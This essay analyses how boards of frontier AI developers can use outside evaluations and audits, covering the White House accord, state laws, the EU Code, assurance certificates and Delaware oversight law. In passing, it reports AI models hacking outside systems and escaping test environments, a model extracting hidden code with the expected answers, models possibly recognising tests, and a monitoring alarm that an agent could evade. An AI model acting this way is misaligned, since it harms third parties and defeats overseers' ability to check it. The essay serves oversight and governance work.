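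The November publications are another example. According to METR, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant. A director who read only the word "qualified" would learn that there was a problem, but not that informed people at both organizations were unsure how big it was.

Investors used to make a similar complaint about audit reports, which they said were boilerplate that told them only whether a company had passed. Over the past decade, standard-setters have responded by requiring auditors of listed companies to describe the matters that gave them most difficulty, such as the value of a struggling subsidiary. The opinion is still a sentence or two, and the discussion follows it. An evaluator could also open with a short opinion and keep everything it writes now. Directors who read only the opinion would miss the discussion, but they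 would probably not have read a long review without an opinion either.

The objection that a verdict would change how developers behave is harder to answer. When METR writes that a threshold has "plausibly" been crossed, no consequence follows automatically. If a qualified conclusion could delay a launch or a share sale, the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the wording. A listed company cannot avoid such disputes by refusing an audit, because the law requires one, but an AI developer can stop inviting the reviewer. For now, evaluators may therefore be able to publish more candid findings without a formal verdict.

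Standard wording would also mislead readers if it were adopted before the work behind it was standardized. In both October and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low. It had read one document for the October review, but had interviews and extensive internal data for the November one. Readers can tell the two reviews apart because METR describes what it did each time. If both had opened with the same approved sentence, a director would reasonably have assumed that METR had done the same amount of checking for each.

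## Audits of AI developers in law, in voluntary agreements and in proposals

A standard opinion on AI risk would require a standard audit, which nobody performs yet, so a board that finds evaluations unsatisfactory can't order an audit instead. It can wait for the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, rely on what its company has promised the White House, or buy one of the certificates that accounting and certification firms sell. These options cover different things, and some are closer to today's evaluations than to a financial audit.

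The main official arrangements in the United States and Europe are:

| Arrangement | Outside check | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work | None | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An annual independent audit | State law | Audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | EU can fine developers since August 2026 |
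| California SB 53 | No audit, but developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | State law | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit | State law | From January 2027 |

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

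Each company is supposed to set up four layers of controls and audits. The first is internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior and keep the models from hacking into other systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure those controls work and any problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls again. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

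The third layer most resembles an audit. The outsider has to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in the words of the accord, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Accountants answer a similar question when they give an opinion on a company's controls over its financial reporting, but they also assess whether the controls are well designed. Suppose a developer has an alarm that goes off when an AI agent contacts any server outside an approved list. The alarm could operate as intended and still miss an agent that secretly sends data out through a server on the list, so an auditor who followed only the accord's wording could approve the alarm.

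The company picks the outside auditor and writes the controls, so it largely sets the audit criteria. The board committee reads the results. The signatories say the four layers will also give customers and the public confidence, but none of the layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's report.

If the report finds a problem, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but nothing else has to happen. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into them, although the agreement relies on outsiders doing so. A company that falsely told customers an auditor had checked its controls could presumably still be sued for deceiving them.

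The accord might do more good inside the companies. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team with such a warning could take it to a committee of directors. That wouldn't depend on the outside auditor, although an auditor could check that the warnings reached the committee.

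### Dates for the auditors, but no qualifications

On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set their first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The company has its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| It has engaged an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
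| It has published a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Those controls have minimum in-house standards | End of January 2027 |
| Independent directors have met to check compliance (a target) | End of January 2027 |

The order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. An accountant would want to see those standards first. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The committee meeting is the only item on the list that the companies merely "aim" for.

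The description of the auditor's role has also changed. In September, an "auditor or evaluator" was to assess the controls. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is management's job. If the auditor does it, someone else has to check whether the monitoring works, or the auditor will be checking its own work. This may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but before signing a contract, a board should settle whether it is hiring the auditor to assess controls or to monitor safety.

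Neither text defines who is qualified. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor.

Anthropic's example shows how much external evaluators can differ. When Anthropic announced in October that METR staff were getting employee-like access, it mentioned its pledge under the accord and named SecureBio and Accenture as its other evaluators. It was also in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic could reasonably call any of these an external evaluator, but SecureBio specializes in biology, METR takes no fee and has mostly studied loss of control, and Accenture is a paid consulting firm that will test models and their safeguards.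 A board committee that heard only that the company had complied with the third layer wouldn't know which kind of check had taken place.

### State laws and the European Code

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't require an audit, but developers releasing a new model must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation.

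These laws still matter to auditors because they turn a company's safety policy into a public claim with legal consequences. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about it. Until recently, a developer could rewrite or ignore such a policy at little legal risk. But these laws don't make anyone responsible for checking whether the claim is true. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that included annual audits, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

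According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start a year later.

A legal duty to be audited removes the biggest weakness of every evaluation so far, which is that the developer can stop inviting the evaluator. It doesn't by itself settle what the auditor should check. The obvious criteria are those in the developer's own published framework. An audit against them would be valuable, because the auditor could establish whether the company had run the tests it promised and whether anyone had overruled the results. An adverse finding would presumably help the state bring a case.

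But the companies that promise the least can pass such an audit most easily. A developer that commits to "appropriate" testing can hardly fail, unlike one that commits to testing every model for 20 business days. This would give companies a reason to make vaguer commitments when they next revise their frameworks. Financial auditors have less of this problem because the companies they audit don't write the accounting rules.

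The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to rules that the companies didn't write. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to running their own tests. The Code roughly defines "qualified" as having expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

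A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The second is if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough (for example, with a public call open for 20 business days) and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible in a field with so few qualified teams, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

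The developer chooses the evaluators and sends their reports, where available, to the EU's AI Office along with its own report on the model. The European Commission can then ask for more information, run its own evaluation and, for breaches of the Act, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A director reading an evaluation of an American model usually can't count on any outside reader having such powers. But the evaluators' reports give the AI Office test results about a model, and the evaluators don't have to give an opinion on whether the company's account of the risk is fair.

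### Auditing the company instead of the model

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most developed proposal for an audit of AI risk. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. The proposal covers companies that keep their models' weights private and whose models are no more than a year behind the best, but not businesses that only use those models.

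An auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, as a financial auditor verifies a company's accounts. The auditor would also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against the developer's own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both tasks require deep access to information that isn't public.

The main argument for auditing the whole company is that people can draw a wrong conclusion about it from a correct result about one part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a filter may block every dangerous request in a test of the public product while employees use the same model internally with the filter off. The result would be accurate but would mislead anyone who took it as evidence about the company. The auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance as well as models, and would cover four kinds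 of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Not every audit would go equally deep. The proposal has a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, meant to tell readers how much they have to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion can cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
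| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, with more claims checked directly | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to rule out significant deception by the company | The same range, even if the company is trying to mislead the auditor | Not yet feasible |

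(These aren't the levels AL1 to AL3 of Charnock and colleagues, which grade the access an evaluator gets and don't grade the confidence a reader should have.)

AAL-4, the top of the scale, is out of reach because it requires an auditor to rule out deception. The auditor would need to know that the model on the test server is the one the company uses, and that the logs are complete and unedited. The auditor would also have to rule out an undisclosed, more dangerous model, which would mean accounting for what the company's chips had been doing for months. This is more than a board gets from a financial audit. Financial audits aim at reasonable assurance, and auditors generally accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them.

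METR's 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 fit AAL-1 at best. Its assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, published in November, is harder to classify. It resembles AAL-2 in that it drew on interviews and internal records and answered a question about the company. But it covered only that question, and Anthropic cancelled one of the planned checks midway.

That assessment is hard to place partly because higher levels on the scale are both deeper and broader, whereas accountants judge depth and breadth separately. An accountant can give reasonable assurance on a single number, such as a factory's carbon emissions, and no assurance on anything else in the company. METR's work was deep but narrow, and a single level can't show both. A board would do better to ask for the level of confidence in each claim than for one AAL for the whole company.

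The proposal deals with the speed of AI development better than an annual audit does. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. For example, a conclusion that depended on the company not giving its agents access to a new system would expire on the day the company gave them access. Auditors would review slow-changing areas like governance periodically, major changes when they happened, and fast-changing areas like the public model's behaviour continuously, with automated tools. An opinion on a company's accounts doesn't need these measures because it concerns a year that has already ended.

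Reports would have a standard structure that includes the scope, the level of assurance and the reasoning. The board would get the full version, and the public might get a redacted one.

Brundage and colleagues write that companies need "a meaningful set of safety and security standards" to be audited against, and strong incentives to comply. They also want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only confirming the ones the company picked. That protects against companies that promise very little, but it means that one auditor could pass a developer that another would fail. Until somebody outside both the companies and the audit firms writes the standards, a reader has to choose between criteria that may be too weak and criteria that may differ from one auditor to the next.

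They also want nearly all developers to take part, because audits cost money and a careless developer that avoids them can make the same safety claims as a careful one for less. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and Microsoft and Amazon weren't among them. Even without a new safety law, governments could require audits from the companies they buy AI from, especially for uses in health and defense.

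### What assurance firms sell today

Companies can already get certificates. The most familiar in the software industry is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the client wants, over other areas such as privacy and confidentiality. The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, publishes the criteria. In a typical examination, the auditor might sample employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts.

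In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC, a start-up that combines certification of AI agents with insurance, announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. According to Desai, the AIUC part adds technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. This improves on a yearly check of paperwork and should suit a business that sells, for example, a customer service agent. But the tests cover the agent as the customer receives it. They aren't designed to establish what the developer of the underlying model does internally with unreleased models, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

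The other common certificate is for ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. The certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, has put people in charge of it, assesses risks and impacts, and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, acting as a kind of "auditor of auditors" that evaluators lack.

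Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certification. Mascellino notes that by the end of September 2026 the company had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases don't mean the certifier did a bad job. ISO 42001 lets a company set many of its own objectives, and the certifier looks for a working process for managing risk. A company can have an excellent process and still assess a risk wrongly, and the audit doesn't include trying to get a model to escape from its test environment.

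These products therefore have much of what evaluations lack, including published criteria, professional discipline and results that different readers interpret the same way. But evaluators study the dangers that most worry a frontier developer's board. A director who received an ISO 42001 certificate instead of METR's report would have a more reliable answer, but to a much less important question.

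### The dispute over who should audit

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, defined criteria, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. An auditor at A-LIGN, a firm in the same business, argues in Federal News Network that the White House accord needs rules for auditors like him. Both would probably gain if the rules required accreditation, since their firms are used to getting it, unlike a small research nonprofit.

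The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is also trying to influence what customers ask for. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, it asked for examples of the evidence banks should expect when an AI system needs a more thorough independent review. Banks that followed such examples would be likely customers for AIUC's certificates. Two AIUC staff are among Brundage's many co-authors.

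None of this makes the argument wrong. Anthropic, which doesn't sell accreditation, conceded in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Desai's warning about a firm that checks controls it helped design applies equally to her own industry. She also writes that assurance professionals and technical evaluators are both necessary, and that neither is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

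Technical evaluators tend to put expertise first. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to bring in several organisations with deep technical knowledge of different risks, and to let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company. The organisations that signed the letter would like to do this work themselves. The best evidence for their view is what evaluators have found, such as METR's discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Someone working through a checklist, without reading the transcripts or knowing what a legitimate solution looks like, would probably have recorded a pass.

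Accountants can also be competent to do some of this work. They have more practice than skilled testers at asking ordinary audit questions, such as whether the launch committee saw the test results, whether an executive overruled the committee and whether the monitoring logs have gaps. Skilled testers can also make mistakes on questions about controls, as METR did in June when it judged OpenAI's monitoring.

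An accounting firm and a specialist evaluator could form a joint team, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia for this purpose. It is harder to decide which of them should lead the team and sign the opinion. If the accounting firm leads, its partners decide how a specialist's doubts affect the conclusion, and they may be tempted to put "plausibly crossed the threshold" in an appendix. If the evaluator leads, no inspector reads the files of the organisation that signs. An accounting firm could at least lose its licence, provided that the regulator treated this work as seriously as an audit of the accounts.

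A more basic objection is that it is too early for anyone to sign an audit opinion. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. If an auditor signs a report that nobody knows how to produce properly, a board could feel safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry, since they list the risk of audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems to solve.

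Financial auditors also started work long before they had good standards, and they learned from their failures. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, didn't exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, hadn't inspected the warehouses or written to the customers who supposedly owed the money, because the profession didn't require either. It began requiring both the following year. This is arguably a reason to start AI audits now, since nobody would have written the rule without the failure. But investors had relied on those clean opinions for years, and a comparable failure in AI auditing could do far more harm.

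The auditors whom the six companies hire by 31 December could carry out agreed-upon procedures instead of giving a full opinion. Such procedures give no assurance and need no settled definition of acceptable risk. An auditor might stage 20 attempts by an agent to break out of a test environment, record that the company's monitoring caught 17 of them, and describe the three it missed. The board committee would then have to decide whether 17 out of 20 was good enough.

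## What directors may rely on and what they can ask for

Company law won't tell a board committee whether catching 17 escape attempts out of 20 is good enough. Courts mostly ask whether directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, and leave the decision to them. The leading American cases come from Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and Google's parent, Alphabet. (SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024.)

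### The duty of oversight

The modern duty comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge thought their case was weak and approved a modest settlement, but he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for finding out whether the company is obeying the law. Ten years later, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable if they never set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for two decades they nearly always lost.

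*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more serious. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but according to the complaint, the board never heard about them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because none of this showed that the board itself was monitoring safety. In 2014, managers had told the directors that a recent audit by an outside sanitation firm had gone well. That is uncomfortably similar to telling an AI company's board that METR has tested the new model.

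In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar suit against Boeing's directors proceed, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and heard about safety issues mainly when managers chose to raise them. After the first crash, the directors put off an internal investigation, and the second crash came less than five months later. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Neither the Boeing case nor the Blue Bell case went to trial, so the two decisions show what shareholders have to allege but not whether they could have proved it.

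Preventing dangerous behaviour by models is surely as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker. But both cases involved safety regulations, and Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. In 2009, for example, a judge dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. Until recently, few safety laws applied to AI developers. Under California's SB 53, a developer that departs from its own published framework can now break the law, so its directors need some way of finding out whether it has departed from it. An outside evaluation can help them do this, provided the results reach the board.

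### Relying on experts

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on reports that officers or employees present to the company. The same applies to reports from outsiders on matters the directors reasonably believe are within the outsider's expertise, if the outsider was "selected with reasonable care by or on behalf of the corporation".

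The section doesn't require the reports directors rely on to be independent. Directors can be protected when they rely on management's own risk report, so an outside evaluation may add much more to their knowledge than to their legal protection.

The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, based largely on a 20-minute talk by a chief executive who hadn't studied the terms. The court decided that the talk wasn't a report they could rely on. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Supreme Court listed ways shareholders can defeat the defence. They can show, for instance, that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, that the directors were to blame for a careless choice of expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.

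No Delaware court seems to have applied Section 141(e) to an AI evaluator, but three cases show how it might work.

A paid evaluator fits the section best, because a developer that hires Apollo Research to test a model for scheming has selected an expert and receives a report. The fee isn't a problem, since companies also pay their lawyers and bankers. Reasonable care would probably include checking for conflicts of interest, so a board that relied on Accenture should record why Accenture's joint business with Anthropic didn't disqualify it. The protection also covers only matters within the evaluator's expertise. A director could rely on a SecureBio report for what a model knows about viruses, but not for whether the company would notice an AI agent breaking out.

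It is less certain that directors may rely on an unpaid evaluator that management gives access to, such as METR. The law doesn't mention fees, and managers who invite METR in are acting on the company's behalf. But they may have done little more than give permission, especially if METR chose the question. A blog post that a director happens to read may also not count as a report presented to the company. A board can fix most of this by passing a resolution that names METR, notes its qualifications and asks for a report addressed to the board. But the resolution wouldn't override METR's disclaimers. If METR writes that it didn't check compliance with the company's thresholds, no director can rely on its report in good faith as evidence of compliance.

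A government institute is the hardest case. The British government, not the company, chose the staff of the UK AI Security Institute. A lawyer could argue that the company selected the institute by agreeing to the tests, but that seems weak. Managers could instead put the results in their own report, which the directors could rely on as the work of officers. Even without Section 141(e), courts presume that directors who inform themselves and act in good faith have made a valid business decision, and reading the institute's findings is a good way to become informed. Directors still shouldn't substitute a government's approval for their own oversight, since the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

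The section therefore protects directors more clearly when they rely on a consultant that wants more of the company's business than when they rely on an institute that doesn't need the company's money. The section was written to judge how directors behave, so a director who relies on a report can be fully protected even if the report turns out to be wrong.

### Who receives the reports

The bodies that could receive an evaluator's report differ a lot in what they can do with it.

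A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business through its power to appoint every director (Fortune, 2026). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings, has the strongest formal powers of these bodies. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general set when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee can require extra safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. On safety matters, the directors of the business must also put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' profits.

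Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' financial interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors through a special class of shares, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as the foundation of the arrangement. But Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

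Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, neither the board nor the Trust normally approves a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with a model. They then "promptly share" the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Trust. Both bodies must approve the report only when a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that other developers' models make the added risk small.

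Under the policy, if the Trust asks for an external review of all or part of a risk report, Anthropic will conduct one, in public or in private. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but it only has to consult the board. Anthropic (2026) dates both of the Trust's powers to 29 April in the policy's change log.

The Trust hadn't used the first power by the time of the August risk report, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also points out. METR has since reviewed two sections, but there is no public sign that the Trust requested either review or has otherwise used the power. It may have asked for a private review, which outsiders might not hear about.

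External review may soon become mandatory. The policy requires it when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The board or the Trust alone can decide that the redactions are significant, but a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In early November, the company told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, although Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. In its amended filing of 10 November, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. It could therefore still argue that no model in the next risk report, due by February 2027, is highly capable. Directors could ask for the review anyway.

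Alphabet and Meta are much larger businesses in which AI is one concern among many, and their audit committees already oversee many other risks. The White House accord calls for every signatory to have an independent AI committee, and Stan reports that each should aim to meet by the end of January. At some of these companies, this committee could be the first body with time to read an evaluator's report properly.

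### A release in seven days

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Thursday. The directors have a report from an evaluator that tested it for five business days, in 25 scenarios, and never saw it try to leave the test environment. They also have an internal risk report that rates the risk of catastrophe as low. (This is more than some boards would have. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release.)

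The directors know that outsiders looked for obvious dangers and found none, and that the company's own experts aren't alarmed. They don't know how the model behaves in other situations, whether it behaved well because it recognised the tests, or whether the company would notice if it behaved badly. The two reports also aren't fully independent if the evaluator relied on the company's answers about training and the internal report cites the evaluator.

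In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 50 have a serious hidden flaw, and five days of testing finds it in 20 of them. The other 980 models get clean reports, but 30 of those are flawed. A clean report therefore reduces the chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw from 5% to about 3%.

Suppose that two more weeks of testing would find another 20 flawed models, reducing the remaining risk to about 1%. If a board already has a clean five-day report, the chance that the extra testing finds a flaw is 20 in 980, or about 2%. A delay that costs $100 million is therefore worth it if catching the flaw before release would save more than about $5 billion. The risk that a model breaks into customers' systems might justify that delay, but the risk that it is sometimes rude to them would not.

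Nobody knows the true numbers for this calculation, and directors should distrust anyone who offers precise ones. The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts matter: how likely the test was to find a flaw, how much more another test would find, and how bad the flaw could be. The directors have a week, so they should ask questions whose answers could change their decision.

| Question | Answer that favours waiting |
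|---|---|
| What has changed since the evaluator tested the model? | The company has trained it further or given it new tools |
| Did the evaluator ask for anything it didn't get? | Yes, and it affects the main conclusion |
| What would the evaluator do with ten more days? | It names a test that could plausibly reverse its conclusion |
| Which evidence for the "low" rating has no outsider checked? | The rating depends on it |
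| Does anyone who worked on the model object to the release? | Yes, and management has no good reply |
| Can the company withdraw the model if something goes wrong? | No, for example because it will publish the weights |

Directors can easily forget the question about objections when they have an outside report. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont mentions neither an outside evaluator nor a board committee. In a company with less cautious managers, the same concerns would have needed another way to reach the directors.

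Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports and hears promptly about any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed its policy would have a less obvious way to reach the board.

The board could also choose a limited release instead of a full release or a delay. It could ask managers to start with a few hundred customers, or to leave out the agent features until the evaluator has tested them. If the worrying answers concern the company's monitoring, delaying the release won't help much while thousands of employees and agents keep using the model internally. The directors should then ask about restricting internal use, even though that wasn't on the agenda.

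At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could make this decision before the board saw the papers. But directors appoint the chief executive and approve changes to the policy, so they could reserve decisions on the riskiest releases for themselves.

### What a board can get that the public can't

A director can read the unredacted report. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them from the board. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so a director who read only the public version would know less than many of the staff.

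Directors can also meet the evaluator without managers present. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to do this with their auditors from time to time, because people are more candid when the chief executive isn't there. A director could ask what management wanted removed from the draft, which conclusion the evaluator is least sure of, and where the evaluator's team disagreed. For example, most of the METR staff who studied Anthropic's acceleration thought progress had roughly doubled, and Anthropic's directors could have asked to speak to those who didn't.

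The most valuable power is to commission work and set its scope. So far, managers and evaluators have mostly settled the questions between them, and neither necessarily picks the one that worries the board. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a committee might ask:

> Could an agent with the permissions our research agents have today contact an unapproved outside server without anyone noticing within an hour?

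An evaluator could test this in a few weeks and give the directors a definite answer. The contract should require the evaluator to send its draft to the committee and management at the same time, so the committee can see what changes after managers comment. It should also require the evaluator to list everything it asked for and didn't get. Audit committees of American listed companies can already hire advisers at the company's expense, and a board can give its AI committee the same right.

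Anthropic already commissions a review that looks much like an audit. About once a year, an outside party assesses whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that the right people received a risk report without considering whether the report was any good. A board could ask the same reviewer to pick a few decisions and trace how the company handled evidence against them.

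The policy's rules for choosing external reviewers would also help a board show that it chose an expert with reasonable care. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't live with anyone there or have family or romantic ties to them. Anthropic also says it shouldn't choose teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. METR has its own donors, but a board should consider whether METR's reputation could survive losing access to every developer.

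A board that wants evidence before a launch has to commission the work months earlier, because none of it can be done well in the last week. Anthropic, for example, asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, and says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before its board and Trust consider the report.

Lawyers may suggest hiring the evaluator through an outside law firm, so that legal privilege keeps the report out of court. This can make people more candid, but directors who later want to show they relied on the report will usually have to give up the privilege.

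### Reports as cover

A cynic would expect directors to use evaluations mainly to protect themselves. Managers can choose a narrow question that is likely to turn up no problems, the board can record that it received the report, and nobody has to ask for more. *Marchand* may even encourage this, because directors now want the minutes to show that they discussed safety. Judges in oversight cases look for a good-faith effort and don't assess the quality of the oversight system. Most judges would probably be satisfied if, before every launch, the board spent half an hour discussing a clean report from a five-day evaluation.

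The usual objection to requesting an evaluation is that the report may be unfavorable and hard to ignore once it is in the board's papers. Shareholders with a proper purpose can demand minutes and board materials before they sue, and the suit against Blue Bell's directors drew on such records. In a 2019 case, shareholders alleged that Clovis Oncology's directors ignored signs that managers were inflating the results of a cancer drug trial by counting responses that the trial's rules excluded. The judge let the claim proceed. An evaluator's finding that a developer had miscounted its safety results would put a board in much the same position.

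A milder example is METR's review in May, which found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim about automated research. The review alone wouldn't make anyone liable, since METR agreed that the risk was very low and Anthropic planned revisions. But if the company later suffered a large loss from that risk, shareholders would want to know what the directors did about the review. Directors would have little to fear if they had discussed it and disagreed for stated reasons, but if they had received it and done nothing, they would be in a worse position than if METR had never written it.

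That last point also weakens the reply, because if a bad report makes inaction harder to defend, a nervous board may prefer not to commission a thorough one. *Marchand* requires directors to have some oversight system, but that system can still be undemanding.

A board can make scrutiny harder to avoid by committing in advance to a yearly assessment, letting the evaluator add its own questions, and requiring managers to explain in writing why they reject any recommendation. It also helps if the people who request the review wouldn't have to defend the launch. Anthropic's trustees nearly meet this condition because they don't normally approve releases. They write a closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), and could use the next one to say whether they have requested a review and, if not, why.
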